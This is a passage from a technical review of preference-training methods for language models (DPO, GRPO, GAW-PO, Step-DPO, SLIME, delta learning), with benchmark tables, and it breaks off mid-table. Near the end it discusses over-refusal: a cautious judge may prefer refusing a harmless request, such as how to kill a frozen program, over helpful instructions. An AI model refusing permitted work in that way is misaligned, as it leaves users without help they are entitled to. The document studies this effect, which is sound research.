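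Some developers now avoid pairing similar responses when they build the data. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models, describes 245,898 pairs made from the best and worst responses in a pool written by models of very unequal ability. An AI judge scored the responses from 1 to 5, and in 97.9% of pairs the two scores were at least two points apart. Only about 1% of rejected responses scored 3 or more. If 3 is the lowest acceptable score, almost none of the rejected responses were acceptable by the judge's standard.

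Taking rejected responses from a much weaker model greatly reduces the risk from pairs in which both responses are good, but it may increase squeezing. A strong model would rarely write what a much weaker one does, so many of these rejected responses may already be very unlikely before training lowers their probability.

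## Acceptable words and steps inside rejected responses

If developers pick a clearly worse response as the negative example, it will usually fail the standard as a whole, but parts of it can still be acceptable. A wrong solution may open with correct steps, and dangerous advice may include a sound warning. The label applies to the whole response, so training lowers the probability of the good parts along with the bad ones.

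A language model writes one token at a time, and the log-probability of a response y is a sum over its tokens y₁, y₂ and so on:

log p(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + log p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + …

DPO lowers the sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens in the rejected response. It multiplies every token's gradient by the same factor, because a preference pair doesn't show which token made the response lose.

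### One mistake in a short calculation

Someone asks for 17 × 24, which is 408, and two solutions form a pair:

- Chosen: 17 × 25 = 425. 425 − 17 = 408.
- Rejected: 17 × 20 = 340. 17 × 4 = 66. 340 + 66 = 406.

The rejected solution has 15 tokens if each number and symbol is one token. The only mistake is the first 66, which should be 68, since the last step adds its two numbers correctly. Both solutions begin with "17 ×", so DPO's upward and downward pushes cancel on those two tokens. DPO pushes down the other 13, including the correct product 340 and the sensible decision to split 24 into 20 and 4.

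The damage would be smaller if the chosen solution had used the same method as the rejected one. Their first nine tokens would then match, and the pushes would cancel until the solutions differed, where one has 68 and the other 66. Correct steps are most likely to be pushed down when the two responses use different methods.

A likely token also gets a smaller push than an unlikely one. If the model gives 340 a probability of 0.99 after "17 × 20 =", the push is 0.01, compared with 0.9 for a mistaken 66 with a probability of 0.1. This partly protects facts that the model predicts with high probability. It protects a choice between two good methods less, because each may have a probability near 0.5, and the push on the rejected method grows as that method becomes less likely.

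### How much of a wrong solution is correct

*Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,000 wrong solutions to mathematics problems. In 88% of them, at least one correct step came before the first error. On average, these correct openings made up 34% of the steps, close to the one in three in the rejected calculation above. So most of a typical wrong solution comes at or after the first error, although some later steps may be valid in themselves, like the sum of 340 and 66.

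The openings can also be useful. A model made 32 attempts at each of 30 competition questions. The researchers sampled 32 continuations from each correct opening in a failed attempt. On eight questions where all 32 attempts had failed, at least one continuation reached the right answer. Extra tries may explain some of these successes, since 32 openings allow up to 1,024 continuations per question.

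Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, added solutions with wrong final answers to the examples that a model learns to imitate. Models trained this way did better on unfamiliar kinds of problem than models that imitated only correct solutions. The researchers attribute the improvement partly to valid reasoning in the wrong solutions and partly to less overfitting.

### GAW-PO: comparing gradients token by token

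In October 2026, Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, proposed a way to spare the useful tokens in a rejected response without anyone marking them. GAW-PO gives each rejected token a weight before DPO begins:

1. For each rejected token, compute the gradient of its log-probability. This is the change to the model's parameters that would make the token more likely. Penalizing the token moves the parameters the opposite way.
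2. Compute a similar gradient for the whole chosen response, scaled so that tokens the model finds easy to predict count about as much as surprising ones. Also average these gradients over all the chosen responses in the dataset.
3. Take the dot product of the rejected token's gradient with each of these two directions, and keep the larger result as the score s. A high score means that penalizing the token would work against chosen responses.
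4. Divide s by the largest absolute score in the same rejected response, and convert the result into a weight: w = σ(−s / s_max).

DPO then runs as usual, except that it multiplies each rejected token's contribution to the margin by that token's weight. Chosen tokens keep a weight of 1.

Suppose that in the rejected calculation the correct 340 scores 2, a neutral symbol scores 0 and the mistaken 66 scores −4. Dividing these scores by 4 gives 0.5, 0 and −1, so the weights are 0.38, 0.50 and 0.73.

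Although the researchers describe weights between 0 and 1, this formula keeps them between σ(−1) = 0.27 and σ(1) = 0.73. Every token is still penalized, and the largest weight is at most 2.7 times the smallest. GAW-PO therefore reduces the overall penalty on the rejected response as well as redistributing it among the tokens.

The published examples show that the weights depend on context. In a chemistry answer, the word "acid" gets a low weight where it is correct and a high one where it is wrong. A marker that opens a code block gets a high weight when the prompt forbids any extra text and a low weight when it does not. A method that compares words without their context would not detect this difference.

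### What the GAW-PO experiments show

Dutulescu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on about 209,000 preference pairs and tested it on 11 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering. Averaged over three runs, GAW-PO scored 41.99, compared with 41.02 for DPO and 39.86 for the model before preference training. TIS-DPO, another method that weights tokens, came second with 41.34.

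GAW-PO's gain of 0.97 points over DPO is uneven across benchmarks. It scored 4.4 points higher than DPO on the reasoning test BBH and 3.4 higher on the coding test LiveCodeBench, but only 0.3 higher on average across the other nine benchmarks. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 3.5 points below DPO and also below the starting model.

GAW-PO also used a learning rate five times as high as DPO's in this comparison, so the 0.97 points may not all come from the weights. In a separate experiment with equal learning rates, the two methods performed similarly at the higher values of β.

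That experiment lowered β from 0.2 to 0.002. A margin of 1 requires the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses to move apart by 10 when β = 0.1 and by 500 when β = 0.002. DPO did best near β = 0.02 and lost almost all of its performance at 0.002. GAW-PO kept improving as β fell and reached 47.82 at 0.002, higher than DPO at any setting.

To test whether the choice of tokens mattered, the researchers trained two more models at β = 0.002. For one, they gave every rejected token the same weight, 0.489, which was GAW-PO's average. For the other, they drew each rejected token's weight at random between 0 and 1.

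| Weights on rejected tokens | Average of 11 benchmarks | HumanEval+ (coding) | BBH (reasoning) | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From gradients (GAW-PO) | 47.8 | 75.4 | 67.8 | 76.6 |
| All equal to 0.489 | 45.7 | 62.4 | 65.0 | 76.7 |
| Random | 44.5 | 53.9 | 64.0 | 76.6 |

Equal weights prevented most of the collapse, even though they do not distinguish correct tokens from mistakes. One likely reason is that giving the rejected response less weight than the chosen one discourages likelihood displacement, as in Balanced DPO.

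Choosing the tokens by gradient added another 2.1 points, and more than half of that came from HumanEval+. A variant of GAW-PO with two average directions instead of one scored 63.0 on HumanEval+, about the same as weighting all tokens equally, so this part of the gain is sensitive to details of the method. On MATH, where correct steps inside wrong solutions should be common, choosing the tokens made no difference.

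### Wrong answers in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers has the same difficulty, with less doubt about the labels because a program can compare each final answer with a known solution. One widely used method is GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The model makes several attempts at a question, and every token in an attempt gets the same weight, positive if the final answer is right and negative if it is wrong. If a share q of the attempts is correct, the weights are:

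correct attempts: (1 − q) / √(q(1 − q))

wrong attempts: −q / √(q(1 − q))

When six of eight attempts are correct, each token in a correct attempt gets an advantage of 0.58 and each token in a wrong one gets −1.73. The more often the model succeeds, the harder training pushes down each remaining wrong attempt, including its correct steps.

In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured what this does to correct answers. They used three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters and sampled eight attempts per question, keeping only questions with both correct and wrong attempts. For each question, they reset the model, made one GRPO update and recorded how much the log-probability of the correct attempts changed. They then repeated the update without the penalty on wrong attempts.

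With the penalty, some correct attempts gained little probability or lost some. For many of these questions, the gain was several times larger without the penalty. A few questions had a larger gain with the penalty.

The wrong attempts were often almost right on the questions where correct attempts gained least. One question was how many odd numbers are among the primes below 30, and the answer is nine. The wrong attempt lists the primes correctly and uses a sound method, but its list of odd numbers stops at 27, so it misses 29 and counts eight. Another attempt reached the correct answer, 770, several times, but kept rechecking until it ran out of space. The program marked it wrong, so training penalized the correct reasoning too.

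Deng and colleagues' remedy, NTHR (negative token hidden reward), estimates how much penalizing each token in a wrong attempt would lower the probability of the correct attempts. A token scores highly if the model's hidden embedding and prediction error at that point resemble those in correct attempts. In the counting example, words such as "odd", "prime" and "intersection" score highly. Training then reduces the penalty on tokens that score above a threshold, which is based on how much the correct attempts influence one another.

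In the single-update test, removing the penalty from these tokens increased the gain for correct attempts on every question shown. Removing it from the same number of random tokens helped much less. This is direct evidence that penalizing some tokens in wrong answers reduces the gain for correct answers.

The effect on test scores was smaller. The table shows averages over five mathematics benchmarks after full training.

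| Model and training data | GRPO | GRPO with NTHR | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, MATH | 11.7 | 12.7 | 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, MATH | 27.0 | 28.5 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 41.1 | 41.9 | 0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DeepScaler | 37.8 | 39.6 | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH | 33.9 | 36.3 | 2.4 |

All five changes are positive, but a few questions can produce them. The 3-billion-parameter model's score rose from 35.0 to 47.5 on AMC, a 40-question benchmark, so it answered five more questions correctly. Those five questions account for its whole average gain, because its gains and losses on the other four benchmarks roughly cancel out.

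Removing the penalty on wrong attempts entirely lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average score from 41.1 to 39.8, and softening it equally on every token gave 40.0. The penalty is therefore useful overall, even though part of it falls on correct steps.

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) makes a stronger case for penalizing wrong answers. Models trained only with this penalty improved at every number of attempts from 1 to 256, and often matched or beat models trained with GRPO. Training only by rewarding correct answers improved results on the first attempt but made the models' solutions less varied, so they did worse when they had many attempts. Penalizing whole answers may have done so little harm because the penalty has only a small effect on tokens the model already predicts with near certainty.

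Penalizing wrong answers can still hold down the probability of correct ones, for the same reasons as in DPO. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025), which studies models that use search tools, derives that this effect is strongest when the model gives the wrong answers a low probability or when they closely resemble correct ones.

### Step-DPO: starting from the first wrong step

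GAW-PO and NTHR estimate which tokens to spare, whereas *Step-DPO* (Lai, Tian and colleagues, 2024) finds the first error and leaves everything before it out of the comparison. People or GPT-4 checked wrong solutions to mathematics problems until they reached the first wrong step. The model then wrote new continuations from the correct steps before it. When a continuation reached the right final answer, its first step became the chosen example and the original wrong step became the rejected one.

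The correct opening is now part of the prompt, so training does not lower its probability. In the multiplication example, the prompt would include "17 × 20 = 340", and the comparison would be between "17 × 4 = 68" and "17 × 4 = 66".

A wrong step can be partly right. In one of Lai and colleagues' examples, the model has to find the remainder when −2505 is divided by 12. The rejected step uses a valid method, adding multiples of 12 until the number is positive, but gives −2505 + 12 × 210 as 30 instead of 15. The chosen step uses long division, so training on this pair makes the rejected step's valid method less likely as well as its wrong sum.

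With 5,000 training pairs, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model solved 54.8% of the MATH test problems before preference training, 55.0% after DPO and 55.8% after Step-DPO. For a 72-billion-parameter model, the figures were 61.7%, 62.5% and 64.1%. Step-DPO beat DPO by 0.8 and 1.6 points, or about 40 and 80 of the 5,000 test problems. The two methods also trained on different text because Step-DPO used newly written steps. Protecting the correct openings may therefore not explain the whole difference.

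*Full-Step-DPO* (2025) avoids the work of finding the first error by using a reward model that scores every step automatically. Liu and colleagues use a similar model only to locate the first error, and their reinforcement learning method then rewards the steps before it and penalizes the rest. All three methods suit mathematics, where an error has a definite place, but an answer that is too long or patronizing may have no first wrong step.

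### SLIME: a soft floor under rejected tokens

Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, limit how unlikely rejected tokens can become, without trying to identify the good ones. They add a penalty to the loss that rises steeply as a rejected token's probability falls:

0.1 · softplus(−log p − 1.25)^2.5, where softplus(u) = log(1 + e^u)

SLIME averages a penalty over the rejected tokens. The penalty grows as a token's probability falls, from about 0.004 at a probability of 0.9 to 0.04 at 0.29 and 2.1 at 0.01. Two other terms raise the probability of the chosen response and stop widening the gap between the responses once it reaches a set size.

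This protects the mistaken 66 as much as the correct 340 if the two have equal probabilities. SLIME therefore relies on its other two terms to make the chosen response more likely than the rejected one.

The tests used three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, trained on UltraFeedback. On Gemma3-4B, removing the penalty lowered the score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality, from 6.15 to 5.74. The score on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, fell from 13.1 to 12.1, which is within the margin of error. These drops are hard to interpret because changing the exponent from 2.5 to 2 or 3 lowered the MT-Bench score by about as much. Removing the term for the chosen response lowered the scores more, to 5.21 on MT-Bench and 11.1 on Arena-Hard. Afanasyev and Iov hypothesize that the penalty preserves valid patterns of language.

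### Measuring damage to acceptable behavior

Most of the gains from treating tokens or steps separately are a few points or less on tests of ability. *Se-DPO* (Zhao, Wang and Wu, 2026) reports larger gains over DPO, up to 9.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 12.2 on Arena-Hard. Its method updates each token's weight during training, whereas GAW-PO fixes the weights at the start. But a better learning signal can raise scores even if DPO was not damaging any acceptable behavior.

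Safety results are scarcer. In *TLRS-DPO*, Ji and Wan (2026) report that a safety classifier judged 86.8% of their model's responses safe. Their method keeps the full DPO loss and adds a penalty on "high-risk" rejected tokens. It counts a token as high-risk when the token has become unusually likely compared with the reference model, so it may miss a harmful phrase and penalize a harmless one.

To test for damage directly, researchers would need to label the parts of each rejected response as acceptable or not, independently of the method that sets the weights. They could then train otherwise identical models with different penalties:

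- on every rejected token, as in DPO
- on every rejected token, with equal but smaller weights
- only on the unacceptable parts
- only on the acceptable parts

Every version except ordinary DPO should apply the same total penalty, so that a weaker overall penalty cannot explain the result. The researchers would also have to tune β and the learning rate separately for each version.

An experiment should measure how often the acceptable behavior appears in responses to new prompts, before and after training. For arithmetic, the behavior could be splitting a product into parts and multiplying each one correctly. For safety data, it could be giving an accurate warning. If penalizing acceptable parts does lasting damage, these behaviors should become rarer in the model trained with only that penalty. They should also be more common in the model trained without it than in the model trained with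 equal weights. Deng and colleagues' single-update test comes closest to this, but it measures the probability of correct answers to questions the model trained on.

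## Results of training on pairs that are both good or both bad

Researchers can control whole responses more easily than the parts inside them. They can choose both responses in a pair, train a model on thousands of such pairs and test it. They have done this with pairs of weak responses and pairs of strong ones, though few of these experiments check each response against a fixed standard.

### Learning from the difference between two weak responses

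Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that training on a preference pair can improve a model even if it already writes better responses than both in the pair. They think the model learns from the difference in quality between the two responses, which they call the delta.

The researchers' simplest test used a trait that a program can count, the number of bold section headings in a response. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 headings per response before training. They then trained copies of it on responses with two or three headings.

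| Training | Headings per response afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitating responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| Imitating responses with 2 headings | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 3 | 6.1 |

In the 3-over-2 pairs, a response with three headings was preferred to one with two. If more headings count as better, both responses were worse than the model's own. Training the model to imitate either kind of response reduced the number of headings it wrote, but training it on the preference between them raised the number far above that of either response. The pairs don't show how many headings are enough, and the trained model turned nearly every word into a heading. Training on pairs with equal numbers of headings left the count almost unchanged.

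The same contrast appeared with ordinary measures of quality. Geng and colleagues removed every UltraFeedback response written by a model about as good as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or better. Training the larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to imitate the remaining chosen responses lowered its average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it from 63.9 to 64.5.

Their largest test replaced the preference data behind Tülu 3, an open language model. Its developers had collected responses from strong models and used GPT-4o to score them, at a cost of about $10,000. In the replacement data, a Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion parameters wrote every chosen response and one with 1.5 billion wrote every rejected response, and no judge scored them. Before this training, the model averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks, close to the larger Qwen model's 57.5. It reached 63.4 when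 trained on the Qwen pairs and 63.0 when trained on the original data.

The Qwen model was stronger in some areas than its average suggests. It scored 63.1 on MATH, while the model in training scored 31.2. GSM8K is a cleaner case because the pairs came from still smaller Qwen models, both of which scored below the model being trained. Those models, with 1.5 and 0.5 billion parameters, solve 66.2% and 39.2% of the problems. Training on their pairs raised the larger model's score from 76.0% to 79.8%.

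A weak model still writes many acceptable responses. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model solves 77.7% of GSM8K problems and the 1.5-billion-parameter one solves 66.2%. If their successes were independent, both would be right on 51% of the problems and both wrong on 8%. So the Tülu experiment shows that a model can learn from weaker models, but probably only a minority of the pairs in it had two bad responses.

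*Varying Shades of Wrong*, a 2024 study by Jihan Yao and others, comes closer to a pure test. As Geng and colleagues describe it, both answers in every pair were verifiably wrong, but one was less wrong, like 406 and 48 as answers to 17 × 24. Training on such pairs could still improve performance on knowledge puzzles and biography writing.

*Olmo 3* describes using delta learning when imitation stopped helping. Further training on reasoning written by a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model made the Olmo reasoning model worse, but pairing the same text with even worse responses gave a useful training signal. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a problem with reusing those pairs. DPO at first lowered the accuracy of Instella-MoE, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. Switching off two mechanisms that spread work evenly among the parts fixed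 this. A conventional model trained on the same recipe had not shown the problem.

### Why the direction can be right when both responses fall short

Geng and colleagues explain the effect with a simple classifier. One set of weights, θ*, labels every example correctly, and the accuracy of any other set depends only on the angle between it and θ*. The cosine of that angle, α, is 0.81 for a classifier with 80% accuracy, 0.59 for one with 70% and 0.31 for one with 60%.

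Suppose a student with 80% accuracy learns to prefer the labels of a teacher with 70% accuracy to those of a teacher with 60% accuracy. On average, each training step moves the student's weights along the difference between the two teachers' weights, each scaled to length 1. The component of this difference toward θ* is 0.59 − 0.31 = 0.28, which is positive even though both teachers are less accurate than the student.

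The rest of the difference consists of the teachers' errors. Errors that the two teachers share cancel, and the others remain. With α₀ for the student, α_c for the better teacher and α_r for the worse one, a small step helps if:

(α_c − α_r) · (1 − α₀²) > α₀ · overlap

The overlap measures how closely the direction of the remaining teacher errors matches that of the student's own errors. With thousands of weights, the errors of unrelated classifiers are nearly at right angles to each other, so the overlap is usually close to zero. In this example, with more than 2,000 weights, at least 90% of possible teacher pairs would improve the student.

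The possible gain is small, however. If all the errors are exactly at right angles, the best step raises the student's accuracy from 80% to 80.2%. A step twice as long cancels the gain, and one 13 times as long lowers accuracy to 71%. Language models gained much more in the experiments, so the theory explains the direction of the effect better than its size.

### When the difference teaches the wrong thing

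Two models can differ consistently in ways that have nothing to do with quality. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how well a single style feature predicts the label when one model writes all the chosen responses and another all the rejected ones:

accuracy = ½ + ½ · |share of chosen responses with the feature − share of rejected responses with it|

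If the larger model uses bullet points in 90% of its responses and the smaller one in 30%, bullet points alone identify the winner 80% of the time. More data from the same two models would not change this figure. When a judge picks the winners from a pool of many models, responses with a given style sometimes win and sometimes lose, so style predicts the winner less well.

Curci and colleagues tested this by rewriting the responses in a preference dataset for a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. Training on the original data, which was made with many models and a judge, raised the model's average on four benchmarks by 4.8 points. Training on data from single pairs of models, without a judge, lowered it by 0.1 points on average. When six other models were trained on data from one pair of Qwen3 models, three got worse, and the other three stayed level or gained much less than they did with the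 original data. Using more models to write the responses, still without a judge, recovered part of the loss for most of the trained models.

These results conflict with those of Geng and colleagues, who used a single pair of Qwen models to match the results of the original preference data for Tülu 3 and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. The two studies used different prompts and mostly different models, and neither shows when a single pair of models is enough. The test with bold headings does show how far training can amplify a stylistic difference.

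Training on these pairs can also make a model less safe. In tests by Geng and colleagues, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was easier to jailbreak than the 1.5-billion one, scoring 57.6 rather than 71.1 for resistance to prompts written to get around safety training. Training on pairs that preferred the larger model's responses lowered the trained model's resistance from 90.1 to 74.7, although it refused plain unsafe requests as often as before. Geng and colleagues suspect that it learned this weakness from the difference between the two Qwen models. Training on the original Tülu 3 data also lowered resistance, to 79.1, so the prompts that both datasets share may explain part of the drop.

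### Replacing the less harmful of two harmful responses

In a both-bad safety pair, training makes a harmful response more likely relative to a more harmful one. Delta learning suggests that this can still make a model safer. Duan and colleagues instead replaced the human-chosen response with an average over several of the model's own responses, a method they call D²O (distributional dispreference optimization).

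They trained Alpaca-7B on about 14,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and rated its answers with a separate scoring model. Lower scores mean less harm.

| Training | Preferred side | Harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 1.36 |
| Imitation | human-chosen responses | −0.35 |
| DPO | human-chosen responses | −1.02 |
| Rejected responses only | none | −0.91 |
| DPO | the model's own responses | −2.97 |
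| D²O | the model's own responses, averaged | −4.27 |
| D²O without moral instructions | the model's own responses, averaged | 1.09 |

Ordinary DPO made the model less harmful, although Kumar and colleagues found both responses unsafe in about 82% of the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs they audited. If the pairs here were similar, the model learned something useful from the difference between two harmful responses. Replacing the human-chosen responses with the model's own worked much better.

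Much of that improvement came from moral instructions, as the last row shows. Duan and colleagues added these instructions to the prompts when they sampled the model's own responses, which made the responses safer and more varied. Without the instructions, the trained model was almost as harmful as the original. D²O therefore depends on good preferred responses, which it gets from the model instead of the dataset.

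Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, improved the preferred responses in another way, by sampling 50 responses per prompt from the model and selecting the one with the best combination of safety and helpfulness. Alpaca gave harmful answers to 66.3% of test prompts after DPO on the dataset's own pairs, and to 58.1% after DPO on the new pairs. For another model, Vicuna, the rate fell from 7.6% to 3.5%. The method also replaced the rejected responses, so the gains may not come only from the improved preferred responses.

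### How much the quality of each response matters

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, varied the two sides of the pair separately. A reward model ranked five responses to each prompt as best, high, medium, low and worst. In one set of runs, the chosen response was always the best and the rejected response varied. In the other, the rejected response was always the worst and the chosen response varied.

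Better chosen responses helped much more than worse rejected ones. On UltraFeedback prompts, improving the chosen response from low quality to the best raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 25.8% to 36.5%. Changing the rejected response from high quality to the worst raised it only from 33.6% to 36.5%. In a further comparison with identical chosen responses, widening the quality gap by changing only the rejected ones added 0.8 to 1.4 points.

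The best-over-high pairs, in which the rejected response ranked second of five, are the closest to both-good pairs. Training on them raised the model's win rate by 20.9 points from 12.7%, compared with 23.8 points when the rejected response ranked last. Pan and colleagues ranked the responses but did not check them against a standard, so the share of acceptable ones is unknown.

Pan and colleagues also work out what DPO learns if, as in the analysis by Pukdee and colleagues, chosen and rejected responses come independently from two pools. With p_w(y | x) and p_l(y | x) for a response's frequency in the chosen and rejected pools, the model that minimizes the DPO loss is:

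p(y | x) ∝ p_ref(y | x) · (p_w(y | x) / p_l(y | x))^(1/β)

Small differences between the pools have a large effect at the usual values of β. If a response makes up 6% of the chosen pool and 5% of the rejected pool, its factor at β = 0.1 is 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.

Pan and colleagues conclude that a model is unlikely to become much better than the chosen responses it trains on. One of their theorems implies that DPO leaves the probability of a good response unchanged if that response never appears in the data. But the theorem treats each response separately, while a real model uses the same parameters for all its responses, so training on some can change the probability of others. In the heading experiment, for example, the model wrote 81 headings after training on responses with no more than three each.

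Both groups started from the same model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, so their results are roughly comparable. The first four rows below come from Pan and colleagues. The last row comes from Geng and colleagues, who used more prompts and measured slightly different starting scores. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions.

| Pairs | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
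| No preference training | 12.7 | 76.8 | 46.8 | 74.3 |
| Best over worst | 36.5 | 80.4 | 62.2 | 77.4 |
| Best over high | 33.6 | 79.0 | 58.7 | 76.0 |
| Low over worst | 25.8 | 79.3 | 56.1 | 76.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 36.1 | 83.4 | 57.7 | 78.6 |

Training on pairs from two small models worked about as well as training on the best-over-worst pairs, except on TruthfulQA. The quality of the chosen responses made a large difference within one experiment, but weaker data could still match the results from stronger data.

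### Good responses as negative examples

Pan and colleagues also tested DPO with fixed, high-quality chosen responses and rejected responses generated by the model during training, so that the rejected responses improved as the model did. The results were almost the same as those from imitating the chosen responses. DPO had an AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 37.6% and a GSM8K score of 79.7%, compared with 35.8% and 79.5% for imitation.

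A short calculation shows why the negative examples did so little. A model's own samples appear in proportion to their probabilities, so the average push from them is:

Σ p(y | x) · ∇log p(y | x) = Σ ∇p(y | x) = 0

The sum is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. Training often pushes down a common acceptable response, but pushing down all the others raises it by the same amount. This cancellation requires samples from the current model and equal weights on all pairs. DPO's weights are nearly equal when β is small, but the samples in a fixed dataset go out of date as the model changes, so the pushes no longer cancel.

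Training on pairs of strong responses from other models can make a model worse. Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets by pairing responses from Qwen 2.5 models of seven sizes, always preferring the larger model's response. Results improved as the average gap in quality grew to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, and then leveled off. The two exceptions were the datasets that preferred the 72-billion-parameter model to the 32- or 14-billion one, which both lowered the trained model's average below its starting level.

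In those two runs, the chosen and rejected responses both became less probable, as in the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues. Geng and colleagues suggest that this is most harmful when both responses are much better than the model's own, because training then makes good behavior less likely. The gap between the two responses was also small in these pairs, so the experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

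### Pairs that models find difficult

Preference datasets do not mark which pairs are close in quality, but a model's errors are some evidence. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, trained models with DPO on half of a dataset and measured their loss on the other half. They repeated this with different splits and called the pairs with the highest average loss difficult.

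Evenly matched pairs should be common among the difficult pairs. If chance decides the label, the expected loss cannot fall below its starting value of log 2. A pair with a clear winner has a lower loss once the model ranks the winner higher.

Removing the difficult pairs raised win rates considerably. Mistral-7B won 12.5% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 after training on all of UltraFeedback and 28.9% after training on only the easier half. Llama-3-8B went from 15.5% to 25.3%. The models trained on easy pairs also tended to write longer answers, and adjusting for length reduced the gains to 12.0 and 6.7 points.

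Reversing the labels of the most difficult 40% of pairs did not help, so wrong labels were not the main problem. Reversing the labels would also not help if the pairs were ties, since neither order is better.

Gao and colleagues instead think the difficult pairs contain real differences that exceed the model's capacity. They found that larger models could use more of the data. Training worked best with about 64% of it for a 3-billion-parameter model and 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one. A larger model should not be better at learning from pure ties, so at least some difficult pairs must have a real winner. They did not judge the responses individually, so some of the difficult pairs may still be ties.

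### Fewer kinds of acceptable answer

Many requests have several good answers, and a model can stop giving some of them without ever giving a bad one. Post-training tends to reduce the variety of a model's answers. The 2025 work on Verbalized Sampling, a prompting method, attributes this to typicality bias in the preference data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this bias as annotators' systematic preference for familiar, typical text over less usual alternatives.

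Even a faint bias of this kind can matter in a both-good pair, where little else separates the responses. Suppose that several answers are equally good, but annotators add a small bonus for typical text, equal to 0.1 · log p_ref(y | x). An answer that is ten times as likely under the reference model then wins 56% of comparisons instead of 50%. Putting this bonus into the formula for the best model p*, with β = 0.1, gives:

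p*(y | x) ∝ p_ref(y | x) · exp(0.1 · log p_ref(y | x) / 0.1) = p_ref(y | x)²

Training squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. Three equally good answers with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% end up at 66%, 24% and 11%. No label in this example is wrong, and more annotators would only measure the bias more precisely. If annotators broke ties at random, the best model would keep the original probabilities.

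Measurements show variety falling, but at different stages of training. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), work by Liu found that imitation training preserves variety and DPO reduces it. After alignment, 40–79% of the questions in TruthfulQA produced answers with only one meaning, which is a loss only where a question has more than one acceptable answer. *Sample What You Say* (2026) cites a finding that models asked to draw a random value from a distribution collapse to a single answer, and that the collapse gets worse at every stage of post-training.

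Biased preferences are only one possible cause of the collapse. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) traces it to how instruction-tuned models draw a single answer, and links this to post-training for instruction following. These models can still describe the distribution correctly, so they have not lost the alternatives.

Verbalized Sampling prompts a model for several answers and their probabilities in one reply. In a test on simple questions, *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that this worked about as well as simply asking for many answers, or worse. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, the simple request covered 92.8% of the possible answers and Verbalized Sampling covered 87.2%. The simple request's high coverage suggests that training made many answers less likely in a single reply without removing them from the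 model.

### Refusals and minority answers

The loss of variety is clear in refusals. Zhang and colleagues gave two models 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful requests and counted how often replies began with the same five words. The most common opening appeared in about 1% of replies to harmless requests and more than 20% of replies to harmful ones. Half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's replies to harmful requests began with "I cannot provide information".

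Stock refusals are safe, but a model can easily stop giving them after further training. Zhang and colleagues trained a Llama-3-8B base model by imitation, using either fixed refusals or explanations written for each request. After further training on harmless data, the share of harmful answers rose from 42% to 80% with the fixed refusals and from 35% to 61% with the explanations. Because this training used no rejected responses, the results bear on the value of varied refusals, not the effect of negative examples.

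Safety training can also make a model refuse harmless requests, which researchers call over-refusal. Preference pairs could cause this when responses are judged only on harmlessness. For example, if someone asks how to kill a frozen program, instructions and a refusal are both harmless. If a cautious judge prefers the refusal, the useful instructions become a negative example. Preferring the instructions would make needless refusals less likely, which is what the developers of Nemotron 3 Nano intended their pairs to do.

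Zhang and colleagues ran XSTest, which mixes harmless requests that sound dangerous with unsafe ones. Models trained on fixed refusals over-refused about as often as models trained on written explanations. This comparison concerns how a model words its refusals, so it does not measure what happens when a helpful answer loses to a refusal.

In their DPO experiments, the researchers paired two safe responses when none of the 50 sampled responses was unsafe. They rejected a safe but unhelpful response, or the weakest one if all 50 were safe and helpful. They did not test the effect of these pairs separately.

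The bias toward typical text also makes minority answers rarer. Suppose a model gives 1957 as the date of Malaysia's independence 80% of the time and 1963 the other 20%. If the bias squares these probabilities and rescales them to sum to 100%, the model would give 1963 only 6% of the time, even if most people accepted both dates. Chua and colleagues measured which answers Malaysians accept but did not train a model on such pairs, so the size of this effect in practice is unknown.

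### Different outcomes from the same training

Several of these experiments improved one outcome and worsened another. The baseline is the model before preference training in the first three rows below, and DPO on the full dataset in the last.

| Training | Improved | Worsened |
|---|---|---|
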